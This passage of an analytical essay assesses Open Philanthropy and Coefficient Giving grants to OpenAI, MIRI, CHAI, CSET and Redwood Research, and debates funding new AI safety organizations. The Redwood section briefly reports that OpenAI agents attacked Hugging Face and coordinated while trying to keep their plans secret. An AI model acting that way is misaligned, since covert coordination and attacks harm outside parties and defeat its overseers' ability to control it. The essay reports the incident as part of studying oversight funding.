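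Open Philanthropy cited shared values more consistently than any of these reasons. It wrote that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned", that Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at low cost, that Russell worried about the same risks, and that MIRI seemed particularly well aligned with effective altruism. Shared values are a sensible thing to look for in a new organization, because it will face many choices that no grant agreement can anticipate. But looking for them can also lead a funder to choose grantees who share its mistakes, a danger Open Philanthropy did not mention for Russell or Matheny. With OpenAI, it at least counted the two groups' different starting assumptions as an advantage.

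Open Philanthropy was less consistent about other donors. It knew of nobody else who might soon give CHAI substantial support, and took this as a reason to give. Russell had about $2.1 million from three other sources, but he had already allocated most of it or soon would, and he did not plan to announce a center without much more. He estimated that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million annually later on. The grant would therefore cover more than half of the first year's spending but only about a sixth of the eventual budget. By contrast, OpenAI's plentiful income from other sources reassured Open Philanthropy, which disliked supplying too much of any group's budget.

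Both positions are defensible, since a center without other donors needs the money more and a laboratory with other donors depends less on any single one. But if either situation can count in an applicant's favor, the number of donors is of little use in telling good applications from bad ones. OpenAI was different because Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for something other than research.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

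OpenAI originally asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) instead proposed giving $10 million a year in general support and forming a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good on its own, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

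Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly), was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such a laboratory could give safety researchers a good place to work, make their subject more respectable, and influence policy if powerful AI seemed near. Through the partnership, Open Philanthropy would also learn about AI research and meet leading researchers.

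Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on a prediction that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI was fairly likely to become extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also reasoned that, since nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, a position inside an important laboratory would be more useful than any single line of research.

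The prediction about OpenAI's importance has held up very well. The grant's success also depended on a second prediction, that one board member could change what the laboratory did when it mattered. Open Philanthropy gave much less justification for that. Karnofsky has since said that the seat was for a few years, to help with governance at "a crucial early time". OpenAI's most consequential decisions came later, so his influence would have had to outlast his time on the board, through rules, staff or habits he helped establish. The 2017 page does not explain how this might happen.

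Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it relied largely on its technical advisors to judge which laboratories were leading the field. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisors it consulted on this. If they were, two OpenAI employees helped to establish one of the main premises of the grant to OpenAI.

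Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for the disclosure, because outsiders could not have raised the objection without it. Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about such relationships five months later, so the lack of similar disclosures for CSET and Redwood is not evidence that no such ties existed.

The more serious omission is the harm the grant might do. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that OpenAI spent most of its effort on advancing AI, and acknowledged its own earlier disagreement with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly. But it did not discuss whether $30 million might speed up the technology it feared, or whether support from a safety-minded funder might attract talent and trust that OpenAI had not earned. Only months earlier, it had kept MIRI's grant to a sixtieth of that amount, partly to avoid endorsing MIRI too strongly.

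Critics have since gone much further, and Karnofsky has acknowledged that some people believe OpenAI has been a net negative for the world. That judgment concerns the whole laboratory and applies only partly to the grant. By Open Philanthropy's own account, OpenAI had significant income from other sources, so it would probably have grown without this money. For the same reason, Open Philanthropy could have claimed less credit if OpenAI had turned out well. The strongest argument for the grant is that OpenAI was going to matter anyway and was better off with a safety advocate on its board. Before accepting that argument, readers would want to know of particular decisions that the advocate changed.

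Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether its partnership with OpenAI had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two still agreed about risk. It intended to review the partnership informally every year and more deeply after three years, when it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or was at least becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help. These are good questions, but Open Philanthropy set no probabilities in advance, so a reader could not tell from the answers whether the partnership had done better or worse than expected.

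Tuna's later comments address a different suspicion, that she and Moskovitz profited from their support for AI labs. She told Forbes India that they had supported OpenAI and Anthropic "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". The couple and their foundation own no part of OpenAI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November. None of this shows whether the 2017 grant made AI safer. According to the magazine, their grants now often fund efforts to influence laboratories from outside, through research, policy advocacy and lobbying.

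### What MIRI's record revealed

MIRI had written in depth about the dangers of advanced AI since at least 2001 and had made technical research its main focus in 2013, so Open Philanthropy could ask for its five best recent results. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics reviewed the results. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the decision-makers then met with their advisors for a whole day.

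The reviewers found most of the MIRI work difficult but unimpressive, although they praised one paper and disagreed sharply about another. Taken together, the results looked like what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors also generally doubted that MIRI's theoretical problems were crucial for making AI safe, particularly if deep learning produced powerful systems within twenty years, though some thought a version of the research could be very valuable.

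MIRI had warned that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were only weak evidence against it. Open Philanthropy knew of no better test, but it noted that Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

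Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years that would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Some of its reasons for giving the money could also have applied to a new group: few people worked on the problem, other funders were unlikely to pay for such unusual research, and Open Philanthropy's assessment of the research might be wrong. MIRI had also begun a second research program, closer to ordinary machine learning, which was in effect a new project with little work to examine.

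Other reasons depended on MIRI's past. Open Philanthropy's advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some reward for explaining early on why it might be hard to give an AI the right values. MIRI had also helped other researchers get started, along with two organizations that Open Philanthropy later funded. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. These reasons don't apply to a founding team, which has no past contributions to reward, and a donor can learn little from them about what more funding will achieve.

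Open Philanthropy also found faults in MIRI's record that a proposal would not have revealed. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety, and it described some of the staff's behavior as unprofessional. MIRI had little contact with academia and, apart from one recent recruit, hardly any practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy could also tell from MIRI's accounts that a small grant would not endanger it, since MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than it took in, and held about $2.5 million in reserve.

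Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure that would best signal its attitude. MIRI (2016) only partly conveyed that attitude. It presented the grant as a "major announcement", its largest to date, which would help it double its research team again. It also mentioned the strong chance of a renewal. Open Philanthropy had chosen not to fund MIRI's fastest growth, but its money, combined with other donations, still supported growth.

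Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017, sooner than planned. It gave $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate, and aimed to supply about half of MIRI's budget. It had received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction (a way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims) from an outstanding machine learning researcher. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had made several other grants in the field. Most of its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical of the research, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

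In 2016, reviewers could not properly assess one of MIRI's results because MIRI had not written it up. Open Philanthropy changed its mind after an expert studied the result, which is how an operating record is supposed to work. Still, an enthusiastic review is less persuasive when it comes after a long search than when it comes from the first person asked, because the more experts a funder consults, the more likely it is that one of them will be excited.

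CHAI had not yet written any papers that could be compared with a graduate student's output, so Open Philanthropy had to judge it on Russell's reputation and his plan. It gave CHAI more than twice as much per year as it gave MIRI. This may well have been correct, since Russell had a far stronger academic record, but a new group can benefit from having no work to criticize. A fair comparison would include a guess at how the new group's work will look after three years, allowing for the disappointments that examination usually brings.

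### The university centers after their launch

Of the five grants, only CHAI's came with a numerical forecast. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that after two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one relevant technical advisor would consider its reputation reasonably good. These are modest goals for a center with a famous leader and more than $5 million, so a 50% chance suggests real doubt, although Open Philanthropy expressed no reservations elsewhere on the page.

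The forecast has problems as a test of the decision, partly because a single forecast at 50% proves little whether or not it comes true. Open Philanthropy was also already supplying more than half of the $2 million and could make up some of the difference itself. In July 2017, it gave $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with the center, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. Open Philanthropy's own advisors also judged reputation.

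CHAI survived and grew. Open Philanthropy added $200,000 in 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs, and in 2021 it renewed its support with $11.96 million over five years, slightly more than twice the original annual rate. The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied, but it is a poor independent measure of success because the same organization made both decisions. Open Philanthropy explained briefly that the money would let CHAI expand its research and student training, but did not say what the center had achieved with the first grant.

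Open Philanthropy set out its doubts about CSET much more openly. It wrote that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice on advanced AI, and that CSET might do harm by drawing attention to the subject and provoking premature regulation. It also wrote that any new organization would run into unforeseen problems, and that so much depended on Matheny that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left.

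Matheny left for the White House in 2021, about two years into a five-year grant. That January, when Good Ventures still named him as CSET's leader, Open Philanthropy had recommended another $8 million for CSET's work on AI and security. In August, after his departure, it recommended $38.92 million over three years. By then CSET had staff, publications and two years of work, and Open Philanthropy had evidently come to trust it without its founder. The original reservation was sound, but it came with a five-year commitment, and Open Philanthropy did not address in 2019 whether it could withhold the remaining money if CSET fell apart when Matheny left.

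CSET reported the grant as $42 million rather than $38.92 million. It described the grant as its third round of funding, enough to sustain it through 2025, and put its total funding at over $100 million. Open Philanthropy's three grants add up to about $102 million, so it had supplied nearly all of CSET's funding. Other funders have since made much smaller grants. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $275,000 grant in October 2024 and credits CSET with helping policy leaders respond to the rapid expansion of AI.

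That is some evidence that CSET filled the intended gap. The grant was meant to make officials worry more about accidents and less about superiority, and it is much harder to know whether they now do. CSET could have become large, respected and frequently consulted without changing their minds. The harm that Open Philanthropy feared is just as hard to assess, because people still disagree about which AI regulation would be premature.

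### Redwood Research

Open Philanthropy gave almost no reasons for funding Redwood. In 2021, it recommended four grants totaling $9.42 million for general support, and described Redwood as a new research institution that worked on alignment to reduce catastrophic risks. It did not identify a gap, discuss the founders, state a term or record any doubts. It also did not say whether the four grants were installments that depended on progress, which would have been a sensible way to fund a group with no track record.

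Open Philanthropy explained the renewals just as briefly. It gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022 and another $5.3 million in 2023. The second amount may have been smaller because the funder had lost some confidence, because Redwood needed less, or because the grant covered a shorter period. By then, Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $25.4 million and had published only a few sentences explaining why. The $36 million that followed in November 2025 was larger than all the earlier grants combined.

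Open Philanthropy published little more than the amounts of these grants, so outsiders have little basis for assessing its reasoning. It may still have had an excellent internal case for them. It had long treated arguing for a grant and explaining it in public as separate tasks, and Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2021 grants, had shown he could examine a research group when he led the extensive investigation of MIRI.

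Redwood's best-known success is its part in the 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) treated that investigation as something Coefficient Giving's $36 million bought.

This overstates the grant's role. The investigators were two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one Redwood contractor, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Earlier grants had supported Redwood for years before it received the $36 million. Without Redwood, METR might have found a third investigator elsewhere, although people with the right expertise are presumably scarce. A field with no such groups would have had nobody to send.

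The investigation was also less independent than its title suggests. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms, let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, and limited the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the whole episode lasted two months. The newspaper still considered the 91-page report the most comprehensive account yet, with alarming details about how the agents coordinated and tried to keep their plans secret. The outside researchers found out things that the public would otherwise have had to learn from OpenAI, or might never have learned.

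Redwood turned out to be useful, and Berger has some reason to be pleased with his organization's early grants. That does not show that the 2021 decision was good, because a careless grant can also succeed by luck. Judging the decision requires looking at what Open Philanthropy knew and expected at the time, and it did not publish any expectation for Redwood that the events of 2026 could confirm. The same three sentences would have been equally compatible with Redwood closing in 2023.

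The OpenAI grant, which Open Philanthropy made to improve safety at the laboratory from within, was also an early bet. Nine years later, an outside group that Open Philanthropy had helped to start was investigating OpenAI after one of the industry's most serious safety failures.

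## When funders prefer a team inside an existing organization

In 2019, Open Philanthropy did not explain why CSET had to be a new center rather than a team inside an older think tank. Any funder considering a founder's proposal also faces the question of whether a new organization is needed, because an existing group with an office, a payroll and a reputation could often do the work.

The funder has to compare three uses of its money: the existing group's own plans, a new team at that group, and a separate organization. For the group's own plans, it should estimate what additional money would achieve. For a new team or a separate organization, it should subtract the value of what the founders and their staff would have done otherwise. If a founder leaves an AI safety group, for example, the funder should subtract the work she would have done there, but the field loses no such work if she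 leaves a job in advertising.

The funder also has to find out whether the existing group could take on the work. Its managers may have no time to supervise another team, or its agreements with AI companies may forbid the research. If the group would refuse, a team inside it is not an option, and the new organization only has to be a better use of the money than the funder's remaining options.

### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

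Hobbhahn (2023) argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing groups were growing too slowly to employ the people who wanted to work on AI safety. He had recently founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and he warned readers that the piece was "certainly biased." As a founder, he stood to gain if funders became keener on founders, although new groups would also compete with Apollo for staff and money. A bigger problem is that much of his evidence came from his own hiring round, which readers could not inspect.

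He accepted that it is normally wiser to join an existing organization and help it grow. He thought AI safety was an exception because so many capable people were being turned away, and said that Apollo's applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new groups. His best guess was that the field had 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places, though he had no solid method for estimating this. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month, while the higher one counted people who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship, and so depends on mentors the field may not have.

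Hobbhahn also roughly calculated how fast the field should grow. He assumed that 100 to 500 people worked on alignment full-time, and that the problem might be as hard as building the atomic bomb or landing on the moon, which he said employed 130,000 and 400,000 people. The field would then need to grow about a thousandfold. If transformative AI arrived around 2040, as the Open Philanthropy grantmaker Ajeya Cotra then estimated, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected transformative AI by 2033 and wanted tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing groups could grow tenfold in four years, but probably not in two.

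Those rates are about 78% and 216% a year. The argument holds only if existing groups reach their limit somewhere in between, and he gave no evidence that they do. The historical comparison is also loose, because most workers on the bomb and moon projects built and operated what a much smaller number of scientists and engineers had designed.

Some later figures suggest that jobs grew more slowly than the number of applicants. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by a founder who helped expand the training program MATS, reports that applications grew by a factor of 1.8 a year from would-be trainees and 2.2 from mentors. The number of working researchers grew by a factor of only 1.25 a year, which would take about ten years to produce tenfold growth. But many applicants may have been unsuitable, and the writer discloses the same kind of interest as Hobbhahn.

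Hobbhahn thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups failed. Many of their employees would otherwise have done no safety work, or would have helped technology companies make AI more capable, and they could take their experience to another group afterwards. He therefore wanted funders to offer up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year's research, and advised founders to try working together for six months before committing to an organization.

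### Whether existing groups could grow instead

The claim that little is lost if a new group fails is more plausible for its staff than for its founders. In the discussion of *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Ben West guessed that most people capable of founding an organization could also be middle or senior managers at an existing one, and would probably do more good there. Someone whom an existing group would gladly put in charge of a team gives up much more by founding a new group than an applicant whom nobody will hire gives up by joining one.

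Hobbhahn replied that it depended on how much managing the person would get to do, how far their research plans differed from the group's, and how fast the field had to grow. He thought a founder could build a team faster than a manager limited by an existing group's pace of hiring. West asked why, since large and small companies tend to grow by similar percentages and the large ones therefore add more people. Shay Ben Moshe added that many people live where there is no AI safety organization and cannot or will not move.

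A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Hobbhahn's post partly answered West. The commenter used to favor enlarging existing groups because they already had managers and administrators, but after talking to people at a few of them, concluded that growth is harder than it looks. Large groups are hard to coordinate and slow to change direction. Their teams also share a reputation, so one team's mistake can hurt the others.

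A commenter named Denis suggested that a group of 100 might double within a year by assigning about 20 people, many of them senior, to work on the expansion full-time. They would first hire 10 to 20 experienced people, who would be ready to train others after three to six months, and keep the new part somewhat separate until they were confident it worked. This plan is sensible for a large company, but in a field of 100 to 500 full-time researchers, few groups could have spared the 20 people.

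Senior researchers are scarce whichever option the funder chooses. A commenter on *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator instead*, a post about an organization that helps people start charities, pointed out that a new technical group would compete with existing ones for the same research managers. Hobbhahn responded to a similar worry by saying that junior people can learn to lead, and that many capable mentors work at big laboratories where they teach few newcomers. A new group adds to the field's capacity if it attracts one of those mentors. Hiring a mentor from another safety group adds a payroll but leaves the number of mentors in the field unchanged.

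Another commenter wondered why some safety jobs paid so well if there were so many good applicants. Perhaps there were too few people who could direct them. If so, a funder should ask who will supervise a new group's work before considering how many people it would employ.

Hobbhahn thought founders didn't need an original research agenda and could spend a year or so repeating other people's experiments, extending existing agendas, or taking on projects that other groups wanted to hand over. This is a reasonable way to train people but a poor reason to start a separate organization, because the group whose work they are copying could probably train them better. If their grant lasts only six months, they will also be tempted to keep copying, since original research takes longer to produce results they can show a funder. A founder with a different agenda has a much better case for a new organization,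 because an existing group may have no use for a manager who wants to pursue it.

Thomas Kwa thought money was the bottleneck. He had heard that the Center for AI Safety was not hiring because it lacked funds, and that another research group, FAR, would hire only one research engineer in the next few months for the same reason. If so, a funder that wanted more people working on AI safety could pay existing groups to hire them. Vaidehi Agarwalla objected that a group's inability to hire proves little unless its work is worth expanding. Kwa later added that he could not be sure funding was the bottleneck because the impact of these groups was too uncertain.

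Zhang, speaking for himself rather than the Long-Term Future Fund, expected funding for founders to remain scarce. He guessed that even if the fund doubled its income, it would support its existing grantees and more independent researchers before funding most new organizations.

Existing groups have since received enough money to allow a modest test of Hobbhahn's claim. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity, and that grantmakers recommended a three-year renewal of $68 million. If the tripling takes all three years, Epoch will grow by about 44% a year, well below the 78% that Hobbhahn thought existing groups could manage. Epoch may grow faster, and it is only one group, but money alone does not seem to make tenfold growth in two years easy.

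### Open Philanthropy's position in 2023

Cotra, a senior program officer responsible for technical AI safety grants, wrote in the discussion on September 26, 2023 that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund some new organizations, along with renewals, academic projects and training. But Cotra added that anyone who tried to start an organization after reading Hobbhahn's post should not assume it would be easy to raise money from Open Philanthropy.

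Her first reason was a shortage of staff. All three teams whose work touched on AI needed more people, and she was the only person who worked mainly on technical research grants. She had started making grants in November 2022 and spent the first few months on applicants affected by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. Since then, she had spent much of her time on existing grants, renewals, and proposals referred by advisers. She was not inviting open applications because she could not have kept up with them.

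This gave existing grantees an advantage that had little to do with the quality of their work. Funders have to decide on a renewal before the grantee's money runs out, but they can put off a new applicant's proposal indefinitely. Referrals also favor people the advisers already know.

Cotra's second reason did concern new organizations. In Open Philanthropy's experience, seed funding often led to complications that did not arise with academic research or career changes, particularly if the founders were young and inexperienced, so it set a different and higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to study or change careers. She did not describe the complications, but the policy makes broad sense because a student whose project fails may lose a year, while a founder may also have employees and promises to other donors. The higher bar does not imply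 that the founder would do better leading a team at an existing group, because it only compares starting an organization with studying or changing careers.

She also said she was "very uncertain about how to think about seeding new research organizations" and could imagine changing her mind. Senior staff had not had time to work out a clear position, so each proposal for a new organization needed a long investigation, which made staff more hesitant to begin one. This hesitancy can keep a funder from developing a clear position, because funders learn to judge founding teams partly by investigating them.

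Tom Barnes commented that he was surprised how few people at Open Philanthropy made grants for work on AI risk, given that it had granted over $300 million for that work. Open Philanthropy was already trying to add staff, and within weeks of his comment Cotra advertised three more positions in technical AI safety in *New roles on my team*. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was ready to take open applications, and *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants that ranged from computing credits to seed funding for new research organizations.

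### Coefficient Giving's advice in 2026

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, its first call specifically for founders. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for applicants, it says that people who cannot give the work considerable time over the coming years may do better to join an important team than to launch something new. It adds that some projects may fit better in an existing organization because of returns to scale, expertise, relationships and reputation, or access to limited resources. Coefficient Giving strongly recommends that founders first talk to anyone who might already be doing the work. It also wants to hear from founders who then decide to propose a new team at an existing group.

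A new organization can overcome some of these disadvantages more easily than others. A large grant can buy computing power, and a fiscal sponsor can handle administration without directing the research. Founders who come from the best existing team bring expertise with them, though their departure weakens that team. But a reputation takes years to earn, and no grant can buy access to an unreleased AI model if the developer admits only two outside groups. The case for a team inside an existing group is therefore strongest when the work depends on trust or access that the group cannot transfer to anyone else.

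A separate organization can be more independent than a team inside an existing one. A group that relies on AI companies for access may hesitate to criticize them, and a new team inside it would have the same problem. But a commenter on Hobbhahn's post argued that more independent groups mean more chances to leak dangerous information, accidentally contribute to AI capabilities, and come into conflict with one another. The commenter wanted new teams to be fully subordinate to the leaders of existing groups. That should reduce the risks if those leaders are careful, but a careless leader could repeat the same mistake across every team.

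Talking to existing groups first takes little effort and may save a founder from duplicating their work. But those groups have a stake in whether the founder goes ahead, since a new organization may compete with them for staff and grants. Coefficient Giving says the conversations will help founders gather credible supporters. A founder who comes away with none may therefore look weaker, even if the group mainly disliked having a rival. The founder should ask an existing group whether it would do the work itself, who would lead it, and when it would start, rather than whether a new organization is a good idea.

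Since Cotra's comment, Coefficient Giving has gone from avoiding open calls to advertising for founders, as *AI safety undervalues founders* had urged funders to do. The funder now considers it part of its job to help create organizations it thinks should exist. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

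Staff time was still Coefficient Giving's main limit. It expected to keep rejecting good proposals so it could focus on its most important bets, and it did not promise to answer every applicant to Tailwind.

Cotra worried about inexperienced founders, while the 2026 guidance focuses more on where the work would be done best and does not mention a higher bar for starting an organization. Experience probably still matters a great deal. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, a well-known alignment researcher, and his success in raising money is weak evidence of an unknown founder's chances.

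Larger grants to existing groups also affect the comparison. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. After a grant of that size, giving the existing group more money is probably a weaker alternative to funding a new organization. But the funder is encouraging its grantees to pay more, which makes potential founders harder to recruit away and means the field loses more when they leave.

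### The harm a weak newcomer can do

Hobbhahn's view that little is lost when a new group fails assumes that the failed group leaves the field mostly unchanged. But a weak group that arrives first may keep a better one out. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) asks founders to take on critical problems "that no one owns". Once a weak group claims such a problem, donors may think they have dealt with it, and a stronger founder may choose a different problem to avoid competing. Publicly embarrassing work may also damage the whole field, as Karnofsky thought had happened in nanotechnology and cryonics.

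Hobbhahn mostly considered the danger that new groups would speed up AI. He wanted funders to choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, and argued that a group with less than about $50 million could not train models close to the frontier anyway. Neither point does much to reduce the risk that a new group embarrasses the field, since even a sincere group with three employees can do that. In response to the related fear that rapid growth would lower the field's quality, *AI safety undervalues founders* recommends high standards for research grants and advanced training. Such standards help only if funders can recognize a weak founding team in advance.

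Waiting for a better group also has downsides. Suppose a weak group would do 1 unit of good a year for five years, and a better group, which might appear after two years, would do 3 units a year for the remaining three. Both figures are net of what the money could do elsewhere. If the weak group would keep the better one out entirely, funding the weak group yields 5 units, while waiting yields an expected 9 units multiplied by the chance that the better group appears. Waiting is better only if that chance is above about 56%.

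If the weak group only halved the better group's chance of appearing, and closed once the better group appeared, the threshold would rise to 83%. If it also did lasting damage worth 2 units, the threshold would fall to 50%. If the horizon were three years instead of five and the weak group kept the better one out entirely, waiting could at best break even. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so waiting is hard for it to justify unless the weak group would do serious damage.

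A funder has good reason to wait if it knows of a better team that is likely to start soon. It should also hesitate if the first group would take something that can't be shared, such as a ministry's only advisory contract, or if the damage from a public failure would be hard to undo. If other funders have turned the group down, that is another reason to pause and find out why.

The argument that a new organization could do harm may just protect incumbents if nobody can name a better team, if an established group had the money and time to do the work and chose not to, or if the funder demands more certainty from newcomers than it ever demanded from that group. Established groups can also damage a field. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, then sixteen years old, even though it believed MIRI had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety. A funder worried about a newcomer can also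 limit the harm without waiting, for instance by making the first grant short and telling other founders that it still welcomes competing proposals.

### An invented proposal

Three founders ask for $1.5 million to search AI companies' records of their AI agents' actions for rule-breaking the companies missed. An existing testing group has confidential agreements with two of the companies. Let one unit be the good the testing group would do with its next $1 million, and suppose the founders' project is worth 4 units if it works.

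A team inside the group would cost only $1.2 million, because it could share lawyers and administrators, leaving $300,000 for the group's own plans. It would have a 60% chance of working, compared with 40% for a separate organization that has to negotiate its own access. It would also take up some of the managers' time.

| | Group's own plans | Team inside the group | New organization |
|---|---|---|---|
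| Expected benefit | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Money left for the group's plans | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Managers' time | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| What the founders would otherwise do | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The team inside the group is the best choice on these figures. If the group refuses to host it, the funder should not pay for the new organization, because the group would do more good by spending the money on its own plans. But if the group has just received a large renewal and its next dollar does only half as much good, its own plans are worth 0.75 units. Then the new organization is the better choice if the group won't host the team.

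Independence could also make the new organization the better choice. If the public would trust a separate organization more, making success there worth 6 units instead of 4, its total would rise to 1.9, slightly above that of the team inside the existing group. But suppose the new organization also has a 10% chance of leaking confidential records, after which the companies would stop sharing them with anyone, a loss of 3 units. Its total falls to 1.6. The existing group could leak records too, but if its experience reduces the chance to 2%, its team's total is still about 1.74. Since no better team is in sight, the risk of a leak is a reason for the founders to improve their security rather than for the funder to wait.

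The founders can check the most important assumptions before anyone pays for a full project. They should ask the companies whether they would share records with a newcomer, because the 40% chance is far too high if the companies would refuse. They should also ask the testing group who would lead the new team and when it could start. If the group likes the idea but cannot name a leader or a start date, the funder should treat that as a refusal.

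## Recruiting founders and sizing their first grants at Coefficient Giving

Since 2023, Coefficient Giving has moved from assessing renewals and incoming applications (passive grantmaking) toward defining projects it thinks should exist, finding people to lead them and offering the money (active grantmaking). A funder that recruits founders must also decide how much to give them before they have any experience running the new organization.

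### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was still passive grantmaking, though on a larger scale than Cotra could have managed alone. It covered 21 areas of technical research and had a budget of roughly $40 million, with substantially more available if applications were good enough. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff expected to answer it within two weeks and hoped to decide on a full proposal within about two months of receiving it. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

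Founders of new research organizations could apply, but Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar that Cotra had described and warned them to expect more due diligence. It applied the same policy to new teams at existing organizations, even though those teams have accounts, managers and a legal identity from the start. So it was probably worried about more than the practical difficulties of setting up an institution, and may have doubted its ability to judge people who had never led a team.

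The usual maximum of $5 million was less than a tenth of CSET's first grant, so a founder with expensive plans would have had to start small or raise money elsewhere. The choice of research areas also limited founders. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had favored subjects its evaluators already knew, and it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some caution was reasonable, because evaluators are likely to misjudge work they do not understand, but the ideas that no existing group wants to pursue will often be unfamiliar to them too.

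Open Philanthropy described its $40 million open call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for its funding. A call that welcomes founders can still fund groups the funder knows well instead of new organizations. For example, Good Ventures records a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research through the call, for collaborations with outside researchers. One grant is weak evidence of where the rest of the money went.

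### Why staff began to look for founders

Late in 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, explained why waiting for applications was not enough. Although the funder had supported dozens of AI projects over ten years, he thought most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI still had no significant project working on them. The main reason, in his view, was that neither Coefficient Giving nor other funders received promising applications for them.

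For example, he wanted software that would let AI companies develop and run their models almost entirely inside protected computing environments, and better ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis. He also wanted a more robust system for reporting AI incidents, technology for verifying that countries were keeping to an AI treaty, and policy advice in important countries that the field had neglected.

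To fill such a gap, staff work out what kind of organization could do it, then look for a suitable founder and try to persuade that person to take the money. They reshape the project around the founder's strengths and strategic views. Muehlhauser thought the funder's earlier attempts had been a great success, but he gave no examples and acknowledged that the method takes much more staff time than assessing applications. He planned to hire recruiters whose job would include finding founders.

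A funder that defines a project has to be careful about judging its own idea. With an ordinary application, an outsider proposes the plan and a grantmaker looks for its weaknesses. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker may have spent months on the plan before a founder sees it, and will want it to go ahead. A founder who needs the money may be slow to point out a flaw. Asking why other candidates declined is a useful check. If nine well-informed people turn down a project and the tenth accepts, the tenth may have more courage than the others or may have missed a problem they noticed.

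*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) makes a different objection. It argues that starting from a funder's view of what should exist works well for ideas someone already has in mind, but that open applications can turn up projects nobody thought to request. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to such projects. This is a strong argument for keeping some applications open, but it does not show that open applications would fill Muehlhauser's gaps. If a funder has wanted a treaty-verification project for years and nobody has proposed a good one, waiting another year is unlikely to produce one.

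Recruiting founders and running calls for proposals take time from the same staff. In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote that his colleagues had closed a call for proposals to make time for recruiting founders, and that he would rather have had enough people to do both.

### The dispute over grantmaker capacity

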